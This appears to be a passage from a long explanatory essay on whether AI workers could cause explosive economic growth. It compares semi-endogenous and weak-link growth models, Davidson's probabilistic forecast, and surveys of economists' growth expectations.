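This is the condition under which Malthusian growth accelerates in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people and output per machine in place of income per person. The fixed factor was land in a farming society, but in an economy of AI workers it might be energy, minerals or tasks that only people can do. We can learn little from land's historical share about how large the new factor's share would be.

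If ψ = 1 and φ is −2.1, the American estimate, growth explodes when the fixed factor's share is below 1/3.1, or about 0.32. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equivalent version of this threshold, output has to rise by at least 0.68 percent for each 1 percent rise in the inputs that people can build.

The next table shows how far the three models agree. It leaves out wear and assumes that AI can do every task except those counted in the fixed factor.

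| Model | Growth if nothing is fixed | If fixed factors have a share of 0.1 | If they have a share of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology fixed | Constant, possibly high | Halves by the time output has risen about 500-fold | Halves by the time output has risen fourfold |
| Technology improves by 1% a year from outside | Rises, doubling about every 70 years | Settles at 10% a year | Settles at 3% a year |
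| Semi-endogenous, ψ = 1, φ = −2.1 | Explodes | Explodes | Fades very slowly |

All three models allow growth far above today's if the share of fixed factors is small, but if it is one third, the exogenous model eventually returns to roughly today's rate. Whether the models agree therefore depends on this share, which nobody can determine from the historical record.

### What an AI worker would have to cost

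Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth, which they define as at least 30 percent a year, in both exogenous and semi-endogenous models. They find it with constant as well as increasing returns to scale, and when investment takes years to become productive. All these results assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks at a realistic cost.

Their calculation with fixed technology shows what "realistic" means. Workers, human or artificial, have a weight of 0.7 in production and other capital has 0.3. Using the size of the American workforce and capital stock, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

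cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They take 10^15 operations a second as the best guess for the computing power of a human brain. At the hardware prices they used, an AI system with that much power costs $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. If the brain instead needs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000 and the same equations give growth of about 6 percent. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the $150,000 cost down to $15,000 in about eight years.

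The $15,000 estimate is probably too low. It comes from dividing one year of brain-equivalent computing by the computing a dollar of hardware and energy delivers over *three* years. A system that works for all three years would cost about three times as much, and growth would then be about 14 percent a year, before allowing for chips wearing out. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robot bodies and treat wear as negligible. They say wear of 30 percent a year would double the required saving rate to 40 percent, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

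Their conclusion could still be right, since cheaper chips and better software could easily make up a factor of three. But growth need not be explosive just because labor can be accumulated. If AI workers are expensive or wear out quickly, reinvesting output will increase their number only slowly.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. Automating research alone might not be enough, because even with better ideas, production would still depend on a human workforce that doesn't grow in response.

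### When one kind of research speeds up another

A single technology level, A, doesn't capture how much easier some research is to automate than other research, or how progress in one field helps others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a network of research sectors. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps design chips. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

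A simplified example shows why the links between fields matter. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads, after one round of research, to a further 0.7 percent improvement in software and 0.4 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to 0.7 percent in chips and 0.4 percent in software. Either field alone would slow down, because each round of improvement would be 0.7 times as large as the last. Together, a 1 percent improvement in both leads to a further 1.1 percent in both, so progress accelerates. An estimate of φ for software alone would wrongly imply a slowdown.

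In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and just 5 percent of other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is best read as an illustration of how strong the feedback loops could be, because the simulation is simple and the trends behind it cover a short period of unusually fast progress. In *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Forethought also separates the loops, and judges the chip production loop more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration by itself.

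### Tasks that hold back the rest

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the opposing case, based on tasks that AI can't do or does only slowly. In their model, growth can stay moderate even when machines do nearly everything, provided the remaining tasks are essential. Growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If ε is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task makes total output unlimited. Below 1, the other tasks still limit output, just as a bakery with unlimited flour can bake only as much bread as its oven can handle.

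Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if AI made some tasks free and unlimited while nothing else changed. Let f be the share of costs that goes to all the other tasks. Output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with ε at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar calculation and find that output is multiplied by (1/f)^(1/(1−ε)). This is larger than Jones and Tonetti's multiplier by a factor of 1/f, because Erdil and Besiroglu let the workers and machines freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti leave them where they are.

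| Share of costs automated | ε | Rise in output if nothing moves | Rise if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90 percent | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90 percent | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The rows for one third show Jones and Tonetti's case, in which AI automates all the work that people do at a computer. Some workers will certainly move to other work in the long run, but an accountant may not become a good electrician, so the truth probably lies between the last two columns. The table also assumes unlimited output on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation raises output no more than tenfold.

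These are one-off gains, and how fast they arrive determines the growth rate. A 100-fold rise would have to happen within about 18 years for growth to average 30 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also rely on higher estimates of ε, between 0.45 and 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3. But the higher estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole. Firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, so this elasticity can be higher than the elasticity between tasks, which could still be low.

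### Slow growth from fast machines

Jones and Tonetti then build a full growth model in which people do move between tasks and new ideas speed up automation. In this model, research depends on output, and φ is −2, nearly the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's value. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about growth despite using similar values for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

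If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show a newer run of this faster case in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

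The slower case has three versions. In one, AI eventually does every task. In another, a few percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti find that the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Decades of growth data therefore wouldn't show whether the last few tasks can be automated, just as early population figures couldn't show a logistic ceiling.

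In their third version, growth in the distant future is also sensitive to the strength of total feedback. The measure of feedback is 0.95, where 1 would mean explosion, and growth very slowly approaches 19 percent a year. If the measure were 0.90, the limit would be 9 percent.

An approximation from their paper makes the disagreement easier to see. While labor's share of income is stable,

growth of income per person ≈ 0.5% + x/(1−ε)

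where x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks. With ε = 0.3 and x = 1.7 percent, their historical figure, growth comes to about 3 percent, a little above the actual rate because other influences have held productivity back. Reaching 30 percent would require an x of about 21 percent, so AI would have to take over half of all remaining human tasks every three and a half years. At the historical pace that takes about 40 years. Raising ε to 0.5 only lowers the required x to 15 percent. The pace of automation matters more than the elasticity, at least within this range.

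Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reaches a similar view of the dispute from the other side. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match typical workers around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Weak links such as energy would remain, but human labor would no longer be one of them. The timing is a bold guess, since it assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. But the paper's reasoning is sound in that a century of slow automation with single-purpose machines may be a poor guide to machines that can learn any job. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

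Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the historical pace of automation is uncertain. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry, and when, and they call this a heroic measurement. If the true pace was half as fast as they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 to at least 0.1 percentage points a year.

Laws can also create weak links by requiring a person in a courtroom or hospital. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades when so much money is at stake. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, failed to stop the smuggling and gave up in the 1840s. But a rule that a doctor must sign prescriptions is much easier to enforce than a ban on technology leaving the country.

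### Does the conclusion just repeat the assumptions?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond objects that explosive growth follows trivially from the assumptions made by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. He argues that once machines can replace people, labor drops out of the equation and output depends only on things that output can buy. Assuming sufficiently high returns then makes output go to infinity.

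He is right that the models only show what would follow if AI could do all the work, and provide no evidence that it will. The long-run record can't show that either. His complaint that the result depends on a knife edge is weaker. It applies to the model Y = A·K, where growth is constant only if returns are exactly constant, but the semi-endogenous condition holds for a wide range of values. Even with fixed technology, a small departure from constant returns takes a very long time to matter, as the 500-fold figure in the first table shows.

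Hammond also expects the returns to research to fall from the level Bloom and colleagues found toward zero, unless there is a major breakthrough. If the ratio ψ/(1−φ) dropped from 0.32 to 0.1, growth would explode only if fixed factors had a share below 0.1. Neither population history nor modern data can show whether the returns will fall this way. Estimates from population history never separated ψ from φ, and the modern data come from a time when people did the research.

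New products could also weaken the feedback loop through ideas. An idea for making pizza doesn't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers, so if extra researchers mostly spread out over new products, progress on each one may not speed up. But the economy could still grow by building more AI workers.

Demand could also limit growth, because AI workers aren't consumers and their output has to go to a human population that is growing much more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that multiplying each person's consumption may be harder than multiplying the number of consumers. They reply that the richest people already consume vastly more than the average with today's technology, so there is room for output to rise by orders of magnitude. This seems right for housing or medical care, but new kinds of goods make the effect on GDP harder to predict. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full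 automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can infer little from theory alone about what full automation would do to measured GDP.

Hammond expects growth to rise temporarily, perhaps dramatically, and then return to a steady rate. He doubts that it would stay at 30 percent. His forecast resembles the exogenous model with a moderate share of fixed factors, so two people who both accept that AI will transform production can still disagree about future growth because they hold different models of it.

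### Where the old disagreements return

The speed of an explosion depends on φ even when its occurrence doesn't. In the semi-endogenous model with ψ = 1 and AI doing all the work, K ends up growing 1−φ times as fast as technology. The scale exponent for output is then

B = z/(1+z), where z = 1/(1−φ) − γ

The reciprocal of the growth rate falls by B every year, so we can calculate how long growth takes to rise from 10 to 30 percent a year once technology and machines are growing in that proportion:

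| Share of fixed factors | Years from 10% to 30% growth, φ = −2.1 | Years from 10% to 30% growth, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 302 | 14 |
| 1/3 | Never | 14 |

The second column uses the American estimate and the third uses Roodman's estimate from the long-run record. Fixed factors hardly matter if Roodman's value is right, but with the American value they determine whether the acceleration takes a generation, several centuries or forever. Since output would pay for the AI researchers, it may be better to use −3.0, the value Roodman got by measuring American research in goods. That would lower the threshold for an explosion from 0.32 to 0.25.

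Partial automation brings φ back as well. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition for an economy where ε is 1 and the human population is constant. Let b be the share of research tasks that machines do and h the share of production that still depends on people. In the version where output is proportional to technology, growth explodes if

b > h(1−φ)

The shared inequality applies here too, with human labor as the fixed factor and b in place of ψ. Suppose that people now account for 60 percent of production and all of research, and that AI takes over the same fraction of human tasks in both. Growth then explodes once that fraction passes 65 percent if φ is −2.1, or 32 percent if φ is 0.2. If ε is below 1 and some tasks always stay human, growth does not explode, however large the fraction.

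The step-change view allows for an AI jump but doesn't specify its size or duration. A world-system or logistic model of population doesn't describe output once machines replace workers. Forecasting with either kind of model requires adding an account of production and research from growth theory.

### How far AI can replace researchers in 2026

The history of the proof of Jones's condition provides some evidence about the premise that AI can do the work of people. The proof in the 2019 chapter contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. In December 2025 Jones asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a proof and received one shorter and cleaner than he had managed himself. The new proof combines the equations for machines and technology into one, then applies the same test for a finite date that Ord uses.

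The system did a task that normally takes a trained theorist. But Jones had chosen the problem, written down the model and included the correct condition in his prompt, so AI replaced him in only one step of the work. His January 2026 paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes the same point about computers, which invert matrices extremely fast while people decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after AI takes over the vast majority of the steps people still do. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with him that the effects on growth will be modest over the next decade or two.

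Other evidence suggests that the remaining steps are shrinking. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, did better than any human applicant on the company's two-hour programming exam. The research organisation METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, is rising rapidly. Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. Models have improved considerably since the exam result and Jones's proof, so both understate what AI can do now.

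The premise therefore holds for a growing number of cognitive tasks, but not yet for most whole jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists, yet today there are more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. AI is further behind in physical work. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years later.

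Computing power also limits how many AI workers there can be. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, a small fraction of the human workforce. Companies have built much more hardware since, and can keep building it as long as the AI pays for itself.

The most useful number for judging the premise is how fast people's share of tasks is shrinking, in both research and production. Jones and Tonetti's figure is 1.7 percent a year, but their data end in 2023 or earlier, before AI could do most of the work described here, so it can't show whether automation has already sped up.

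## Using history in a forecast of AI-driven growth

A forecaster doesn't have to pick one growth model. The usual method is to give each model a weight, work out what each one predicts and average the predictions. Evidence changes the weights by a simple rule:

new odds between two models = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first ÷ its probability under the second)

Much of the long-run record has little effect on a forecast, for one of two reasons. If two models predict a historical fact equally well, that fact doesn't change the odds between them, however striking it is. And if the models make the same forecast, it doesn't matter to the forecast which of them is right.

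### What the main features of the record add

The growth rate of world output has risen tenfold at least twice since 5000 BCE, which is strong evidence against forecasting methods that assume a constant long-run rate. Davidson examined two statistical forecasts of income to 2100 in which growth varies around a fixed average. In both, the estimated average is about 2 percent, so 30 percent growth is more than 25 standard deviations away. He notes that fitting such a model would produce a constant average even if the data clearly accelerated, so the tiny probability of fast growth results from assuming a fixed average. Past increases show that growth can rise above its old range, but they do not show when it will do so again or by how much.

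Growth accelerated during a period when more output led to more people. Nearly all the surviving models include this Malthusian feedback, even those in which extra people invent nothing, so it hardly changes the models' relative weights. But it limits extrapolation, because a curve fitted to those centuries applies to the future only if the number of workers rises with output again.

Growth in rich countries stopped accelerating once higher incomes no longer led to larger families. This is strong evidence against models in which growth depends only on the size of the economy. It is weaker evidence about why the acceleration ended, because this happened only once and other things changed in the same decades. For example, research may have started to run into steeper diminishing returns. If that was the main cause, AI workers would speed up growth less than the demographic explanation suggests.

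Frontier growth then stayed near 2 percent despite much more research, which favours semi-endogenous models. Because population growth is slowing, these models *lower* the growth forecast for a world without AI workers. Davidson assigns about 75 percent probability to the semi-endogenous explanation of the steady growth. He also considers a model by Pietro Peretto in which growth stays steady because new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. Under that model, 2 percent growth could continue, but the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population. Davidson finds this hard to reconcile with how concentrated many markets have become.

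AI hasn't yet moved the frontier off this trend. The United States economy is growing by 2.6 percent in 2026 and should grow by 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on large American banks' year-end forecasts.

These 150 steady years can't distinguish a model in which growth stays at 2 percent forever from one in which growth takes off once machines can replace workers. Both predict steady growth over this period, since no such machines existed. The steady years are evidence against frequent jumps with unknown causes. Suppose we knew only that 150 years had passed without a jump, and considered every possible frequency equally plausible beforehand. The chance of a jump by 2100 would then be 74/(150 + 74), or about one in three. Counting all the years since farming began gave about 1 percent instead. The steady period alone can't bring the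 chance close to zero, and the estimate depends mostly on which years we count.

Finally, no economy at the frontier has grown at 30 percent a year. China averaged 9.5 percent from 1979 to 2018, but it was catching up with richer countries. None of the surviving models predicts 30 percent growth with a human workforce, so its absence doesn't help us choose between them. But it leaves us without evidence on whether permits, construction and supplies of materials could keep pace with such growth. Davidson replies that people already run businesses that grow by 30 percent a year. This is weak evidence, because a fast-growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do.

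### A worked average of two models

This example compares two models that we consider equally likely before looking at any data. In the unconditional model, growth depends only on the size of the economy. In the loop model, growth accelerates only if the number of workers rises with output. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

Up to 1900 the two models predict nearly the same growth, so let the data be 1.2 times as likely under the unconditional model. After 1960 they predict very different growth, so let the data be 50 times as likely under the loop model. (With bell-curve errors, this would happen if growth came in exactly where the loop model put it and 2.8 standard errors below the unconditional model's prediction.) For simplicity, the years in between favour neither model. The odds on the unconditional model are then

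1 × 1.2 ÷ 50 = 0.024

which is a probability of 2.3 percent.

Now forecast whether growth will reach 30 percent a year before 2100. Let the unconditional model give this a 95 percent chance whatever happens with AI. The loop model gives it 2 percent if AI can't replace workers and 60 percent if it can. The averages are

without AI labor: 0.023 × 95% + 0.977 × 2% = 4%

with AI labor: 0.023 × 95% + 0.977 × 60% = 61%

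If the chance that AI can replace workers in time is 45 percent, the overall forecast is 30 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Without AI labor | With AI labor | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 61% | 30% |
| Data up to 1900 favour the unconditional model 5 to 1 | 10% | 63% | 34% |
| Data up to 1900 favour the loop model 5 to 1 | 2% | 60% | 28% |
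| Data after 1960 favour the loop model only 5 to 1 | 20% | 67% | 41% |
| Forecaster ignores all data after 1960 | 53% | 79% | 65% |
| Chance that AI can replace workers is 10% | 4% | 61% | 10% |
| Chance that AI can replace workers is 90% | 4% | 61% | 55% |

Switching from strong early evidence for one model to equally strong evidence for the other changes the overall forecast by only 6 percentage points, whereas varying the chance that AI can replace workers moves it from 10 to 55 percent. Better population figures for ancient Rome would therefore barely change the forecast.

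Early data matter a little more if the loop model's rival is a step-change model in which extra people never sped up invention. Suppose the step-change model puts the chance of 30 percent growth at 5 percent without AI labor and 30 percent with it. Averaging the loop and step-change models then gives a 22 percent chance of such growth at even odds, 25 percent if early data favour the loop model 3 to 1, and 19 percent if they favour the step-change model 3 to 1.

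Counting the same ancient data more than once can also distort the forecast. Suppose a forecaster finds that each of three population series up to 1900 favours the unconditional model 5 to 1, and multiplies the results. The early evidence now seems to favour that model 125 to 1, and the overall forecast rises from 34 to 76 percent. If the early figures in all three series come from the same atlas, the true ratio is still about 5 to 1. The same error can be harder to notice when someone cites a curve fitted to world output and another fitted to world population as separate support, since the ancient output figures are mostly population figures.

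### Davidson's three accounts

The chances of 2, 45 and 60 percent in the example come from Davidson, who sorts long-run forecasts into three "stories". The standard story extends the growth of frontier income since 1900, and its forecasts range from a marked slowdown to growth of around 4 percent. The explosive story extends the acceleration of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the ignorance story, the forecaster trusts neither of the other two stories and gives some weight to both their forecasts and to outcomes that neither predicts.

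He thinks that someone who believes in step changes should accept the ignorance story. There have been too few jumps to predict when the next one will come, but ruling out another requires a reason why they have stopped. Being unable to imagine another jump isn't enough, since people in 1600 probably couldn't have imagined the factories that came later.

Davidson finds the ignorance story reasonable but gives more weight to the feedback between people and ideas. His probabilities for growth in world income per person this century are:

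| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| No such period, but more than 5% a year for over twenty years | about 8% |
| Average growth of 1.5% to 5% | about 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% | about 40% |

(They add up to slightly more than 100 because he rounded them.) The single most likely outcome is slower growth than today's, even though the report is known for its discussion of explosive growth.

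Very little of the 30 percent comes directly from ancient data. He estimates a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do anything a top remote worker can, based on expert surveys, the cost of computing and the history of other technologies. He chose 2080 to leave time for growth to build up. If AI could replace workers in every job, he gives an 80 percent chance to models in which this has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it, which multiply to 60 percent. Without AI of this kind, he gives explosive growth from some other cause a 2 percent chance. History mainly affects the 80 percent, because he trusts theories that explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth after it.

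He says that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15 to 60 percent. Halving the 45 percent, for instance, lowers the total to about 15 percent. He claims more firmly in his report that the probability exceeds 10 percent. He made the estimate in 2021, and AI has advanced enough since to justify raising the 45 percent.

### What to do with a date like 2047

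Roodman meant his median date of 2047 to challenge conventional forecasts. He borrowed the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's distinction between an inside view, which is based on the details of the case, and an outside view, which is based on how often similar things have happened before. On the inside view, world population will level off, poorer countries will finish catching up and growth will settle at 2.5 percent or less. Roodman's model supplies an outside view, which he wanted forecasters to weigh against the inside view rather than substitute for it.

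He reads the infinity as "directional". Output can't become infinite, but it may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it may collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs, such as natural resources. Either way, the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It is reasonable to use the model this way, but not to quote 2047 as the forecast date of an explosion, because that date applies only if growth still depends on size alone. In the worked example, the model that produces such dates keeps 2.3 percent of the weight, so its date should get about the same weight.

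The date also changes a lot with modest changes in method. Davidson built a simple alternative to Roodman's equation that lists how the growth rate changed each time world output rose by 60 percent, then draws future changes at random from that list. It projects forward from recent slow growth, whereas Roodman's equation implies a quick return to the old curve. It also gives an observation from 3000 BCE only 23 percent of the weight of one from 2000. The median date for growth to pass 30 percent moves from 2044 to 2093, with a 10 percent chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never does. Most of the delay comes from starting at the recent growth rate, and reducing the weight of old data adds only about ten years. Davidson thinks his version overcorrects, since growth might return part of the way to the longer trend. Neither version accounts for the fall in birth rates.

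### What economists expected in 2025 and 2026

Surveys of economists produce much lower growth forecasts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) about American growth between October 2025 and February 2026. Some questions asked them to assume a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in total output for 2045 to 2049.

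| Group | Overall forecast | Rapid scenario | 80 percent range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. But even if certain of it, the median economist would expect growth to be only one percentage point higher. Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive.

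This is a problem for anyone who assumes the 60 percent in the worked example. If the loop model's chance of 30 percent growth with AI labor is 5 percent instead, as a rough stand-in for the economists' scepticism, the overall forecast falls from 30 to about 5 percent, and the chance that AI can replace workers barely affects it. The comparison is inexact because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, and the survey's horizon is 2050 rather than 2100. But the gap is too large for those differences to explain easily.

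The economists' reasons rely heavily on the modern record, such as the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030. The lack of precedent is a weaker reason for doubt about 2050, if AI can do most human work by then. In a separate poll, the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed that AI would speed up growth, because growth has been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations. His argument is sensible for a ten-year forecast, but it hardly applies to machines that could replace researchers.

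Later surveys are somewhat more optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes an October *Financial Times* survey in which 54 percent of 94 economists expected AI to bring significant growth to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point, so this result can't be compared with a forecast of 30 percent growth.

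Published forecasts differ just as widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote the head of Anthropic as saying that growth could reach 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and that standard theory allows double-digit growth. But they call such growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They suggest thinking first about the level of income, because over 15 years 4.7 percent growth doubles it and 16.6 percent growth multiplies it by ten.

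Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs several things to happen together. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, people must keep spending on what it produces, firms must invest, cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must speed up research. The list is a useful check on simple models, though faster research may not be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth could pass 30 percent with technology fixed, if AI workers were cheap enough.

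Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person won't grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) explains that the rise must be measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count, and puts the odds at four to one against. At those odds, betting against such growth makes sense only for someone who thinks its chance is below 20 percent. That person could still agree with Davidson's 30 percent for the century, because the bet ends 67 years before his forecast does.
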